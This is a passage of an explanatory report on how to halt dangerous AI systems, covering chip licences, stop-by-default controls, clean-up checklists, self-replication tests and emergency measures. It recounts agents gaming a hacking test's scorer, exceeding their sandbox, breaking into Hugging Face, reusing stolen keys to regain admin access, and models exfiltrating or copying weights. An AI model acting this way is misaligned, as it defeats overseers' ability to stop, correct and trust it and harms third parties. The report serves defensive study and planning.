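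A licence of this kind also applies to a chip regardless of what it is computing. If an operator runs a dangerous model and a hospital's booking system on the same chips, refusing the licences stops both. The issuer has to know which chips to refuse, so it needs good records of who has them and where they are.

### Finding the chips

A server could help to verify a chip's location by sending it a signed message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be much more than 1,000 kilometres away by fibre. Using several servers in different places could narrow down the location further. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said in December 2025 that it had built optional software to help customers locate their chips.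 This may help an owner find a stolen chip, but an owner who wants to hide a chip can leave the software off.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, assessed how ready such measures were. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They distinguish between the capacities to restrict training, post-training (adapting a model after its main training) and inference (running a model). To shut down an existing system, a government needs the capacity to restrict inference, because a ban on training leaves finished models running.

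A "high" rating means that no technological hurdles remain, and a "medium" rating means that the measure would take significant effort to implement. A "low" rating means that the measure has no working prototype or that important aspects of it are still undefined.

| Measure | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Track chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Inspect data centres periodically | High |
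| Monitor or restrict computing at the level of the data centre | High |
| Concentrate chips in a few registered data centres | Medium |
| Track chips through their own hardware | Low |
| Monitor or restrict computing through the chip's hardware | Low |
| Monitor or restrict computing through software | Low |

The ratings are preliminary, and they cover technology, not whether governments would agree to use it. OpenAI has since built a working stop system out of software, called Control Room, but this doesn't contradict the low rating for software. Control Room was built to stop OpenAI's own jobs, and OpenAI's own staff run it. A government would need software that an unwilling company couldn't quietly disable, and Barnett and colleagues note that software may be easier to subvert than other controls.

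Versions of the licensing technology already exist, according to Axios, but engineers would need to harden them against sophisticated attempts to get around them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to coordinate to include the mechanism in every new chip. Nvidia opposes the idea, and in 2025 its chief security officer argued that a kill switch in a chip would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. The danger is real, since anyone who stole the issuer's key could license forbidden chips, and an attacker who disabled the renewal service could eventually stop every chip that depends on it.

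Licensing only new chips would also leave existing ones uncontrolled. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If every new chip needed a licence from the start of that period, and no old chips wore out, 90% of computing power would be under licence at the end. The other 10% would equal all the computing power that existed when the rule began, which was enough to run the largest models of that time. Governments that want to use licences in an emergency would have to introduce them years earlier, and in the meantime they would depend on inspectors and switches at data centres.

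### Stopping by default

A licence stops a chip unless someone acts to keep it running, whereas most off switches do nothing until someone uses them. Railways have long used the first approach. On many trains the driver has to keep pressing a handle or pedal, so the brakes come on if the driver collapses.

Control Room also stops jobs by default. If it breaks down, detects tampering or is switched off, the inference engine refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers until the service returns. An agent that attacked Control Room to avoid being stopped would therefore stop both itself and everyone else's research. Kubernetes, by contrast, keeps instances running by default when the servers that hold their instructions fail.

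OpenAI has proposed a similar default for decisions about training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September escape, argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Under such a rule, a run would end if nobody could justify continuing it. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries, though OpenAI describes that as an aspiration.

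Which default is better depends on how often each would go wrong and how much damage that would do. Let a be the yearly chance that people need to stop a dangerous system, f the chance that their command then fails, and H the harm that follows. A switch that needs a command has an expected cost of afH a year. A control that stops by default avoids that harm if it works, but causes n needless stops a year at a cost of c each. Stopping by default is better if

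nc < afH.

Suppose a is 1%, f is 20% and H is $9.9 billion, so afH is about $20 million a year. A research laboratory that has two needless stops a year, at $1 million each, loses $2 million a year and should choose stopping by default. For the electricity operator in the scenario, a needless stop might cost $100 million. One every two years would cost an average of $50 million a year, so the operator should keep the switch that needs a command unless it can make needless stops rarer or cheaper. A fallback that cuts the damage from each stop to $30 million would reduce the average to $15 million a year, making stopping by default the better choice.

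A disruption makes a command more likely to fail just when people need it. If f rises to 60%, afH rises to about $59 million, and stopping by default is better even without the fallback. But the disruption may also disable the renewal service and so stop the system during a blackout, when its work is most valuable. A needless stop then could cost far more than $100 million.

The operator could reduce this risk by having the system lose its powers in stages when nobody renews its permission. After a day without renewal, the agents might lose the ability to change their own software but continue to plan repairs. After three days they might only be able to advise the remaining human planners, and after a week they would stop. Staff at two or three sites could each hold a key that extends the permission for one more day, so that a broken phone line wouldn't force a shutdown.

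The system must not be able to renew its own permission. Otherwise its repair agents might treat an expiring permission as a fault and renew it, and the control would stop the system only if the agents let the permission expire.

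## Checking that a stopped system stays stopped

A halt command or an expired licence ends the instances that are running. The operator then has to make sure that nothing can start them again. A monitor that shows no activity isn't enough, so someone has to look for accounts, keys, stored files and spare copies of the weights that could bring the system back. OpenAI had to do this in July 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a site for sharing AI models and datasets.

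OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes what its responders did and gives times in UTC. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They didn't examine OpenAI's clean-up, so the account of what responders removed later in July comes only from OpenAI.

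### Agents stuck on impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct internet connection and no approved way to contact the others. But they could all install software through Artifactory, a shared service that stores software packages. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' maximum ability.

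The tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave notes for one another on the shared service. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the factors that help explain what happened.

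The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. According to METR, they were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. Neither investigation describes a plan to escape or avoid shutdown. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, so outsiders can't check how much its wording encouraged the agents to persist.

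In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that adding the standard instructions and software from its public products could make the models over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the test. This is reassuring about the public products, but the most capable models usually run inside the company first, and this time they ran without those protections.

### Two alerts and a rebuild

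Agents had been leaving notes on the service since May. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board, as well as some internet access that the rules didn't allow. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the service and created accounts of their own.

The next day a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The report doesn't give their reasons, but a hacking test would normally produce some suspicious traffic.

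The run continued, and on 29 June the agents began running their own commands inside the service. On 4 July they used it so heavily that it failed. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories (storage areas for packages) and software that the agents had installed. The responders took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

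A rebuilt service came online at 01:16 on 6 July. Responders had blocked the flaw that gave agents administrator access, removed a shared credential from new jobs and restricted the requests agents could make. The new service started empty, so every message on the old board was gone. Later that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the service failed.

Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. The repair was weaker than that figure suggests, because the agents that got through needed about a day at most. They were taking hacking tests, which OpenAI had resumed only on 7 July. The quiet on 6 July was weak evidence that the repair worked, because the agents most likely to cause trouble weren't running. By the afternoon of 8 July, the agents also had a new message board.

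The new agents had none of the old messages to guide them, but most of the conditions that produced the first board remained. OpenAI had trained the main model during the weeks when agents were using the earlier boards, and its review found that training had sometimes rewarded improvised communication between agents. The new agents therefore probably had this habit in their weights. They also faced the same impossible tasks. Responders had replaced the shared service with a similar one, which contained another flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about.

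OpenAI also restarted the tests without using everything its staff had learned. The people who handled the June alert had identified the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't know on 5 and 6 July that the board existed or how much the agents' communication mattered. An alert that staff close as harmless needs to stay on the system's record so that whoever approves a restart will see it.

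### The breach and the keys left behind

Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. The Record reports that when the company disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had already told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible.

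OpenAI didn't know about its own role either when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a worried customer, to ask whether its data was affected. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its role on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

Many of the attacking agents had stopped long before that. A large share of those on the board stopped together at around 01:30 on 12 July. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably killed them. Nobody cleaned up after them because nobody knew it was necessary.

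On 13 July, some of the remaining agents stole the key that the shared service used to sign administrator passes. Key material from the earlier activity stayed in the service's storage, where other agents could read it. On 19 July, agents running a different model found it and used it to become administrators again.

They could now issue themselves a new pass whenever they needed one, so, as OpenAI points out, they didn't need to keep a hidden program running on the service. If responders had ended every process from the earlier attack, the system would have looked quiet, but the way back in would still have been open. Locking up the weights of the model that led the attack wouldn't have helped either, since any capable model could have used the key.

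An alert about this activity arrived at 12:03, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and created another administrator account. If OpenAI's later 30-minute rule had applied to this alert, responders would have paused the runs about two hours before the agents read those secrets.

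### A group that outlasted its members

Although each agent ran for a limited time, the group lost little when one ended. The agent that started the main message board was running low on budget, so it sent a file of findings and unfinished projects to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent then assigned work to many others. Agents also backed up their notes on the board because their sandboxes sometimes reset and erased their recent memory.

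One team of agents depended on a shared file that one of them maintained. The file disappeared, and that agent didn't answer. A teammate tested its own copy, announced that it would restore the file unless somebody objected, waited, and then restored it. The first agent later returned and resumed monitoring. A Kubernetes controller similarly replaces missing instances, but these agents had worked out the arrangement themselves.

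After 13 July, another set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted some of its conventions. METR didn't study these agents, because they fell outside the dates it had agreed with OpenAI.

To help the other agents, some with little budget left volunteered for experiments that could crash their sandboxes or make them fail their own tasks, and other agents sometimes pressured them to go ahead. Agents like these might well pass a test that checks only whether an agent resists being stopped, because they seem to have put the group's project ahead of their own runs. A better test would stop one agent, start a new one in the same environment and check whether the new agent continues the first one's work.

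These stories are less certain than the overall counts. The investigators had around 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and only six days at OpenAI's offices. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although instances of the same model made up about 5% of the agents involved. METR warns that the model made errors, often took the agents' point of view, and may have exaggerated how well they coordinated.

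### How close this came to the self-repair scenario

In the electricity scenario, an entrenched system keeps running through a disruption, repairs itself and closes off the ways people could have stopped it. The table compares those steps with the events of June and July.

| Step in the scenario | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| People depend on the system | No customers relied on these agents, and stopping them cost OpenAI mostly research time |
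| The system keeps working through a disruption | The shared service failed, and staff rebuilt it and restarted the tests |
| It restores what it has lost | Agents rebuilt the message board, regained internet and administrator access, and replaced a missing file |
| It closes flaws that responders could use | Neither investigation records this |
| It removes its supervisors' access | Neither investigation records this |
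| Nobody knows how many copies are running | OpenAI found another version of the model six days after reporting the whole family shut down |

The agents did restore lost access, the step with the least evidence behind it before 2026. But OpenAI's staff brought the service back, approved the restart and launched tens of thousands of new agents. The episode is therefore closer to Emotet's return, in which people restarted the system, than to a machine that keeps itself running.

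The agents are not reported to have taken the steps that would have made a shutdown much harder. By 19 July they had administrator control over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and might have been able to lock some staff out, but OpenAI describes no attempt to do so. It also reports little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to the automatic scorer. The evidence is weaker for 19 July than for the attack on Hugging Face, because METR examined events only up to 13 July.

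The agents' goal may explain why they left the responders alone. They were working toward a passing score, and for most of the time no human was in their way. A system that has to stay online to do its job, such as the electricity planner, would have more to gain from closing a flaw or an unused account. The incident is good evidence that agents can recover from a partial clean-up, but it gives little indication of how they would treat people openly trying to shut them down.

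### The chance of finding everything

In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six workloads that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts, for a total of 339 items. This total covers only what responders found, but it can be used to work out how thorough such a search has to be.

Suppose there are 339 items and responders find each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that they find all of them is

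0.99³³⁹ = 0.033,

or about 3%. On average they would miss 3.4 items. To have a 95% chance of finding everything, they would need to find each item with probability

0.95^(1/339) = 0.99985,

which means missing only about one item in 6,600. People who search by hand through logs and account lists won't do nearly that well.

The first result is too pessimistic because it assumes that each item is found or missed independently. An engineer looks for the 311 repositories with a single search for a pattern they share, which will probably find all of them or miss a great many. Suppose responders run three searches, one for each kind of item, and each search has a 99% chance of finding its whole group and otherwise finds nothing. The chance of finding everything is then 0.99³, or 97%. The average number of missed items is still 3.4, but a failed search for repositories would leave all 311 in place.

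A real clean-up falls somewhere between these two cases. The more the searches rely on the same method, the more damage a mistake in that method can do. Agents could also leave something that none of the searches cover, like the key material in the service's storage. Even the most careful listing of accounts would not find that.

The items also differ in importance. An abandoned repository full of old messages may do no harm, but one working administrator account can create new accounts and repositories after responders have left. Even if responders have a 99% chance of finding each of the 22 accounts, they have only an 80% chance of finding them all. They should therefore deal first with anything that can create something else, such as administrator accounts, signing keys and automatic restart tools, and then repeat the search in case anything new has appeared.

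The largest uncertainty is how many items there were to begin with. A method ecologists use to count fish in a lake can help estimate this. Two teams search separately. Suppose the first finds 300 items and the second finds 290, including 270 (90%) of those the first team found. If the second team also found 90% of all items, the total is 290 ÷ 0.9, or about 322. Together the teams found 320 different items, so about two are probably still missing.

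This estimate works only if the second team is no better at finding items the first team found than items the first team missed. If both teams use the same logs, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. To avoid this, one team might start from the logs and the other from the machines and their disks.

Rebuilding a service is usually better than searching it for every change the agents made. If an operator erases the service and reinstalls it from a clean source, responders have to check only what they carry over, such as customer data or a list of accounts. If they carry over five items and have a 99% chance of checking each one correctly, they have a 95% chance of getting all five right, compared with 3% for the long search.

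But the rebuild of 6 July failed within two days, because the new service had its own flaw and the same model was soon using it. In its response on 20 July, OpenAI removed what the agents had left and, this time, also changed the conditions that had let them come back. It began to rebuild the whole cluster, including its database and storage, blocked ExploitGym from running, and cut off most network access. It later removed Artifactory from that research environment.

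### The version that turned up on 29 July

The agents' weights took longer to deal with than their accounts. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload using that family of research models was shut down, and the company had locked the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference related to the main model and its derivatives, so some workloads had probably still been running after the first report. On 29 July staff shut down another version from the same family, which received little traffic.

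This mistake is easy to make because there is more than one file to find. During training, engineers save the weights at intervals, and each saved version, called a checkpoint, is a complete model that someone can run. Researchers copy checkpoints to other machines and train new models from them. Someone who set up one of these copies or new models months ago may be on holiday when the order to shut everything down goes out.

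Staff who look for activity will tend to find the busiest versions first. Suppose a forgotten version receives requests at random, once a week on average. The chance that it receives none in six days is e^(−6/7), or about 42%. Staff would have to watch for three weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A checkpoint that nobody is running receives no requests, so staff can't find it this way however long they watch.

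An operator therefore also needs a list of the files that contain copies of the model's weights. To make it, the operator should search its storage for any file large enough to be a copy, check what is loaded on its chips, and ask every team that had permission to download the weights. This is much easier if the operator has recorded each copy from the start. The list still covers only the machines the operator can inspect.

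OpenAI moved the checkpoints it had found into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began encrypting the stored checkpoints with new keys. OpenAI (2026) said on 28 July that it had deactivated the main model and restricted researchers' access to it. This was sensible, but it also prevented METR's investigators from questioning the model or running new experiments on it. If investigators are likely to need a model, the operator could keep one copy in a sealed laboratory with no network connection and require two people to approve each use.

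### Before declaring a shutdown complete

Once the computation has stopped, the person in charge should be able to confirm each of the following, with evidence from someone other than the team that did the work.

1. Responders have copied the evidence and taken the copy offline. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep certain information for investigators, and METR could reconstruct the July attack only because OpenAI still had the messages and transcripts. But the same storage held the key material that later agents used, so no running system should be able to read the preserved copy.

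2. Engineers have rebuilt every affected service from a clean source. They have also fixed or removed whatever let the system in, and have listed and checked everything they carried over from the old service. Tools that restart jobs automatically no longer have instructions to bring the system back.

3. Staff have replaced every key and password that the system could have read, whether or not anyone saw it being used. After 19 July that would include all 956 secrets. Signing keys come first, since their holder can make new passes. Staff should install the new keys only on rebuilt machines, because an agent that still controls an old machine could read the replacements too. Outside companies need to hear about any of their credentials that the agents obtained, as Hugging Face did.

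4. The operator has accounted for every copy of the weights, including checkpoints, derived models and copies held by partners. For each one, a named person has confirmed that it is deleted or locked away. If a copy is missing, the shutdown isn't complete, and the operator should say so publicly if the missing copy could be dangerous.

5. A second team has tried to restart the system, using only what is left. This test should take place in a closed environment and include the kind of work that caused the trouble, since a quiet day with the difficult jobs switched off proves as little as 6 July did. If the operator plans to run a related model on the rebuilt service, the team should also check whether new agents find their way back to the old behaviour.

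6. One person has the authority to approve a restart and has read all the earlier alerts, including those that staff dismissed. OpenAI's plans after the incident include deciding who may approve restoration.

7. Monitoring continues after the announcement, for long enough to catch the least frequent job that could restart the system. If some task runs once a month, a week of silence isn't enough, and Emotet came back about ten months after the police had taken over its servers. The people watching shouldn't expect a warning from the agents themselves. METR found only three to six agents that even considered alerting a human to what the others were doing, and none of them did. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, so the operator should keep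 the response team together and ready to stop the system again.

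## Stopping copies that the operator does not control

An operator can list and lock every copy of a model's weights on its own machines, but not the copies that other people hold. Responders have to find those copies, often in other countries, and remove them faster than new ones appear.

### Released, stolen and self-copied weights

Copies most often end up outside a developer's control because the developer publishes the model's weights, which anyone can then download. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that people can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any separate monitoring, and that the developer can't patch copies it doesn't host. In late 2025 the institute estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones.

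Running an open model costs little. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used a version of the Chinese model Qwen whose weights fill about 119 gigabytes. It runs on two high-end chips that rent for $5 to $8 an hour, and a smaller version needs one chip at $1 to $2 an hour.

Unpublished weights can leak or be stolen. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its first LLaMA model, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum. A thief needs only brief access to the files, since a connection of one gigabit per second can carry 119 gigabytes in 16 minutes. Running the largest models takes more chips and more skilled engineers, which a government could supply more easily than a criminal gang. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments strengthen the security around weights. The best time to do so is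 before a theft, because nobody can undo one.

A model could also copy itself, but it would first need access to its own weights, which a model that customers use over the internet normally doesn't have. It would then need to rent a suitable machine or break into one.

A copy outside the operator's control can't automatically do everything the original could. If someone stole the weights of a model that plans electricity repairs, their copy couldn't dispatch a repair crew unless it also had working credentials. Replacing the operator's credentials therefore limits the harm even when nobody can find the copy.

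### What tests of self-copying have found

The UK institute's RepliBench breaks self-copying into tasks, such as buying computing power or passing a financial service's identity checks. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on a new machine and staying there. The tasks are simplified, and the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

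Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole process in 2026. They told each model to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start it. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The Claude and GPT models couldn't reach their own weights, so they copied Qwen's weights instead.

| Model | Successful copies, excluding refusals | Runs in which the model refused |
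|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 3 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 46 of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 77 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 11 of 59 |

If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4 succeeded in only 15% of its runs and the larger Qwen model in 7%. But the refusals were inconsistent, and owners of an open model can train it not to refuse.

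The researchers also gave the smaller Qwen model one prompt on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, the new copy made another in Finland, and that one made another in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help.

These servers were much easier targets than most real ones. Each had a simple flaw, no defences, suitable chips and an address that the researchers supplied. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines with the right chips that a model can break into. Live in the Future reports that Palisade's public simulator produces up to 13,000 copies in 12 hours, which Palisade calls an upper bound. That would require the copies to double every 53 minutes and never run out of poorly defended servers.

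Ordinary malicious software has copied itself for decades, as a security expert, O'Reilly, points out in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He adds that, as far as he knows, no one has made a locally run language model do this outside tests. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, also considers the threat less new than it seems. However, a capable language model needs expensive chips, so it can run undetected in fewer places than a typical computer worm, which is small enough to run on almost any office computer.

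That limit may not last. In October 2026 Anthropic warned that small models could be months away from copying themselves onto household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes the company saying that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down". Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the process in simplified tests with some security steps removed, while models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled.

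*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) instead tested whether AI models could write a new, small language model that could reproduce inside a closed test environment. Five of nine leading models wrote one whose offspring also reproduced. Models small enough to run on the researchers' own computers failed. The smaller Qwen model could copy existing files to another machine, but writing a replicator from scratch seems to need a more capable model.

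Most of these tests measure whether a model can copy itself when told to. The UK institute has seen no model try spontaneously, but models have tried under particular conditions. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Fortune (2026) reports that in Potter and Song's experiments, models copied out another model's weights to save it from shutdown. For now, a person who deliberately sets a model to copy itself is more likely to start an outbreak than a model acting on its own.

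### Whether the copies would last

METR (2024) argued that no decisive barrier would stop rogue agents from multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or millions of people. It calculated that agents with 5% of the market in one kind of email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so money was less of an obstacle than it had expected. At $1 to $2 an hour per chip, $100 million would keep about 6,000 to 11,000 instances of the smaller Qwen model running for a year.

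Earning money illegally is easier for AI copies than spending it on thousands of chips without anyone noticing. A cloud company can ask who the customer is, and a bank can freeze the account. Copies on hacked machines don't have to pay for chips, but the owners may notice that their chips are busy. Copies that earn enough to expand also leave more victims and more payments for investigators to trace.

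Competition may also weaken the copies over time. Legitimate companies have far more chips and keep training better models, so an old copy will have more trouble earning money or breaking into newly patched systems. A rogue copy could switch to a newer open model, but it would still have less computing power than the companies defending against it.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued that uncooperative AI systems would probably spread better than cooperative ones. EleutherAI, a research group, has since modelled this competition and treats the question as open. Its central estimate gives neither group an advantage, with wide uncertainty in both directions. The evidence that somebody could start a population of copies is stronger than the evidence that it would survive years of attempts to remove it. Even a population that eventually died out could do great harm in its first few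 months.

### How fast people would have to remove them

Suppose the copies would double every five days if nobody removed any. Nobody has measured this outside a laboratory, so the figure is only an illustration. The number of copies then grows at a rate of

g = ln 2 ÷ 5 = 0.1386 a day.

If responders remove copies continuously at a rate of r a day, N copies become N × e^((g − r)t) after t days. The number falls only if r is greater than g, so responders must remove more than 13.9% a day. At 20% a day, the time for 10,000 copies to fall to one is

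ln(10,000) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1386) = 150 days.

The result depends somewhat on whether responders remove copies continuously or in batches. If they removed one batch at the end of each day, they would need to remove more than 12.9% of the copies each time for the number to fall, and removing 20% would bring 10,000 copies down to one in 109 days. Daily batches work faster because continuous removal at a rate of 20% a day removes only about 18% of the copies that were there in the morning, as the number still running falls during the day.

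The number of copies falls only if responders can remove half of any group of copies in less time than the copies take to double. The table shows what happens to 10,000 copies that double every five days while responders continuously remove them.

| Removal rate per day | Time to remove half of a group | Copies after 30 days | Time until one is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9% | 10 days | 80,000 | Never |
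| 13.9% | 5 days | 10,000 | Never |
| 20% | 3.5 days | 1,600 | 150 days |
| 35% | 2 days | About 20 | 44 days |
| 69% | 1 day | Fewer than one | 17 days |

Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a large organisation to detect an intruder. If responders took that long to find and remove half of the copies, the population would double every ten days, as the first row of the table shows.

Slowing the spread also helps. If owners patched their machines and the doubling time rose from five days to 20, removing 20% of the copies a day would eliminate them in 56 days instead of 150.

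Responders have to remove every copy. If they stopped with one left and the number of copies kept doubling every five days, there would be 10,000 again after about 66 days.

The model also assumes that every copy is equally easy to remove, which is too optimistic. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 copies run at hosting companies that answer complaints slowly, so responders remove only 10% of them a day. If these copies spread only to similar hosts, there would be about 33,000 of them after 150 days, while the other 9,900 would have fallen to about one. The average removal rate can therefore look high for weeks while the copies at the slowest hosts come to outnumber the rest. Growth would slow, however, as the copies ran out of machines with suitable chips.

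### Cloud companies and borders

Most chips that can run a large model are in data centres, so cloud companies could remove many of the copies by suspending accounts, but they need to know which ones. Air and colleagues list some signs that a model is copying itself, including very large file transfers, unusual chip use and new software for running models. All of these are routine for a company that develops AI, so automatically blocking accounts that show them would stop many innocent customers.

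The companies would do better if they shared what they found. When one company closes an account, the customer may open another elsewhere with the same payment details or stolen identity. A warning to other providers within an hour could prevent that. The companies would need legal permission to share customers' details and an agreed way to confirm warnings, because a false one could take a rival's customer offline.

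Sites that distribute models can also help by removing dangerous ones. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine. If the site had removed the model, the agent would have had to get the weights in a slower way, although people who had already downloaded them would still have them.

Copies on privately owned machines are harder to reach. Police usually need a court order to enter a building or change somebody's computer, and a foreign court may take weeks to respond. Eight countries acted together against Emotet, but they could choose when to act. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers, AI safety institutes and governments improve coordination across sectors and borders before an incident. An agreement to do this should name a contact in each country who can act at night, and specify what evidence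 is enough for a temporary disconnection. Chip licences would affect only machines with new chips.

### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher proposes a framework for deciding how drastic a response should be. It has three levels:

- Class 0 measures affect at most a single data centre. Examples are closer monitoring and isolating one system.
- Class 1 measures restrict important infrastructure. Governments might shut down groups of data centres, disconnect parts of a network or disable robots.
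- Class 2 measures shut down infrastructure such as the power supply on a wide scale, and would probably harm billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water.

How people use these measures depends on the problem. If automated systems are interacting too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which cut a connection automatically and allow a quick restart after checks. If an AI is adversarial, officials should escalate deliberately, authorising each step and keeping it in place until they have verified that the threat is over.

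In the framework, containment removes what the copies need to operate, such as computing power or network connections, while neutralisation removes the copies themselves or whatever could start them again. If officials only contain the copies and then reconnect the network, they are roughly back where they started. Restarting a rebuilt service without changing what let the agents in is the same mistake.

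Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures once the damage from an incident is about as large as the damage the measures would cause. This rule would keep officials from blacking out a country over a minor outbreak. But if copies double every five days, officials who wait ten days for that much damage to occur will face four times as many copies. They should therefore compare the damage a measure would cause with the harm they expect if they wait.

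The paper acknowledges that the boundaries between classes are unclear and that it doesn't address the international coordination a distributed system would require. Gruetzemacher thinks governments could introduce circuit breakers now, with little political difficulty, modeled on those in electricity grids and stock markets. That is plausible for a switch within one company or country, but much less so for the proposed global breakers, because governments would have to let a shared rule disconnect parts of their own networks.

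### Three measures of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three extreme measures against an AI that has spread worldwide and threatens catastrophe. Vermeer chose measures that could have global reach and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice.

A nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground produces an **electromagnetic pulse** that can damage electronics over a wide area. At a peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse induces about 500 volts in a one-centimetre wire, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to a tenth of its strength, and data centres may have similar protection. Nobody can determine how well the pulse would work without detonating a weapon.

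Each explosion would also strongly affect only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. The pulses could cripple electricity grids and communications that people would need to survive and to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. An AI with backups or shielded machines could recover while people were still without power. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option, and that cutting power to particular data centres would be better where officials can identify them.

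**A global internet shutdown** would be meant to stop the AI from spreading and keep its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

The companies that run the main long-distance networks could make most of the internet unreachable by no longer announcing the routes that traffic follows. To bring this about, the United States would need to control nearly all these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.

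Officials could instead shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that operate these servers have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, once stored copies of the records expired. An AI that kept its own list of numerical addresses could still connect to other computers.

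People could also physically disconnect cables. There are more than 1,500 internet exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt a large majority of internet traffic. Private cables, satellites and connections within countries would still carry the rest.

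An internet shutdown would disrupt payments, public safety and the control of power and water supplies. It would contain the AI, but responders would still have to remove the existing copies, and they would have to do so without the internet. In the growth model, suppose a shutdown stops all copying but also cuts the removal rate from 20% a day to 5%, because staff have to visit each machine. Clearing 10,000 copies would then take 184 days, compared with 150 days with the internet on. A shutdown makes more sense if the copies are spreading too fast for responders to keep up, or using the network to do immediate harm.

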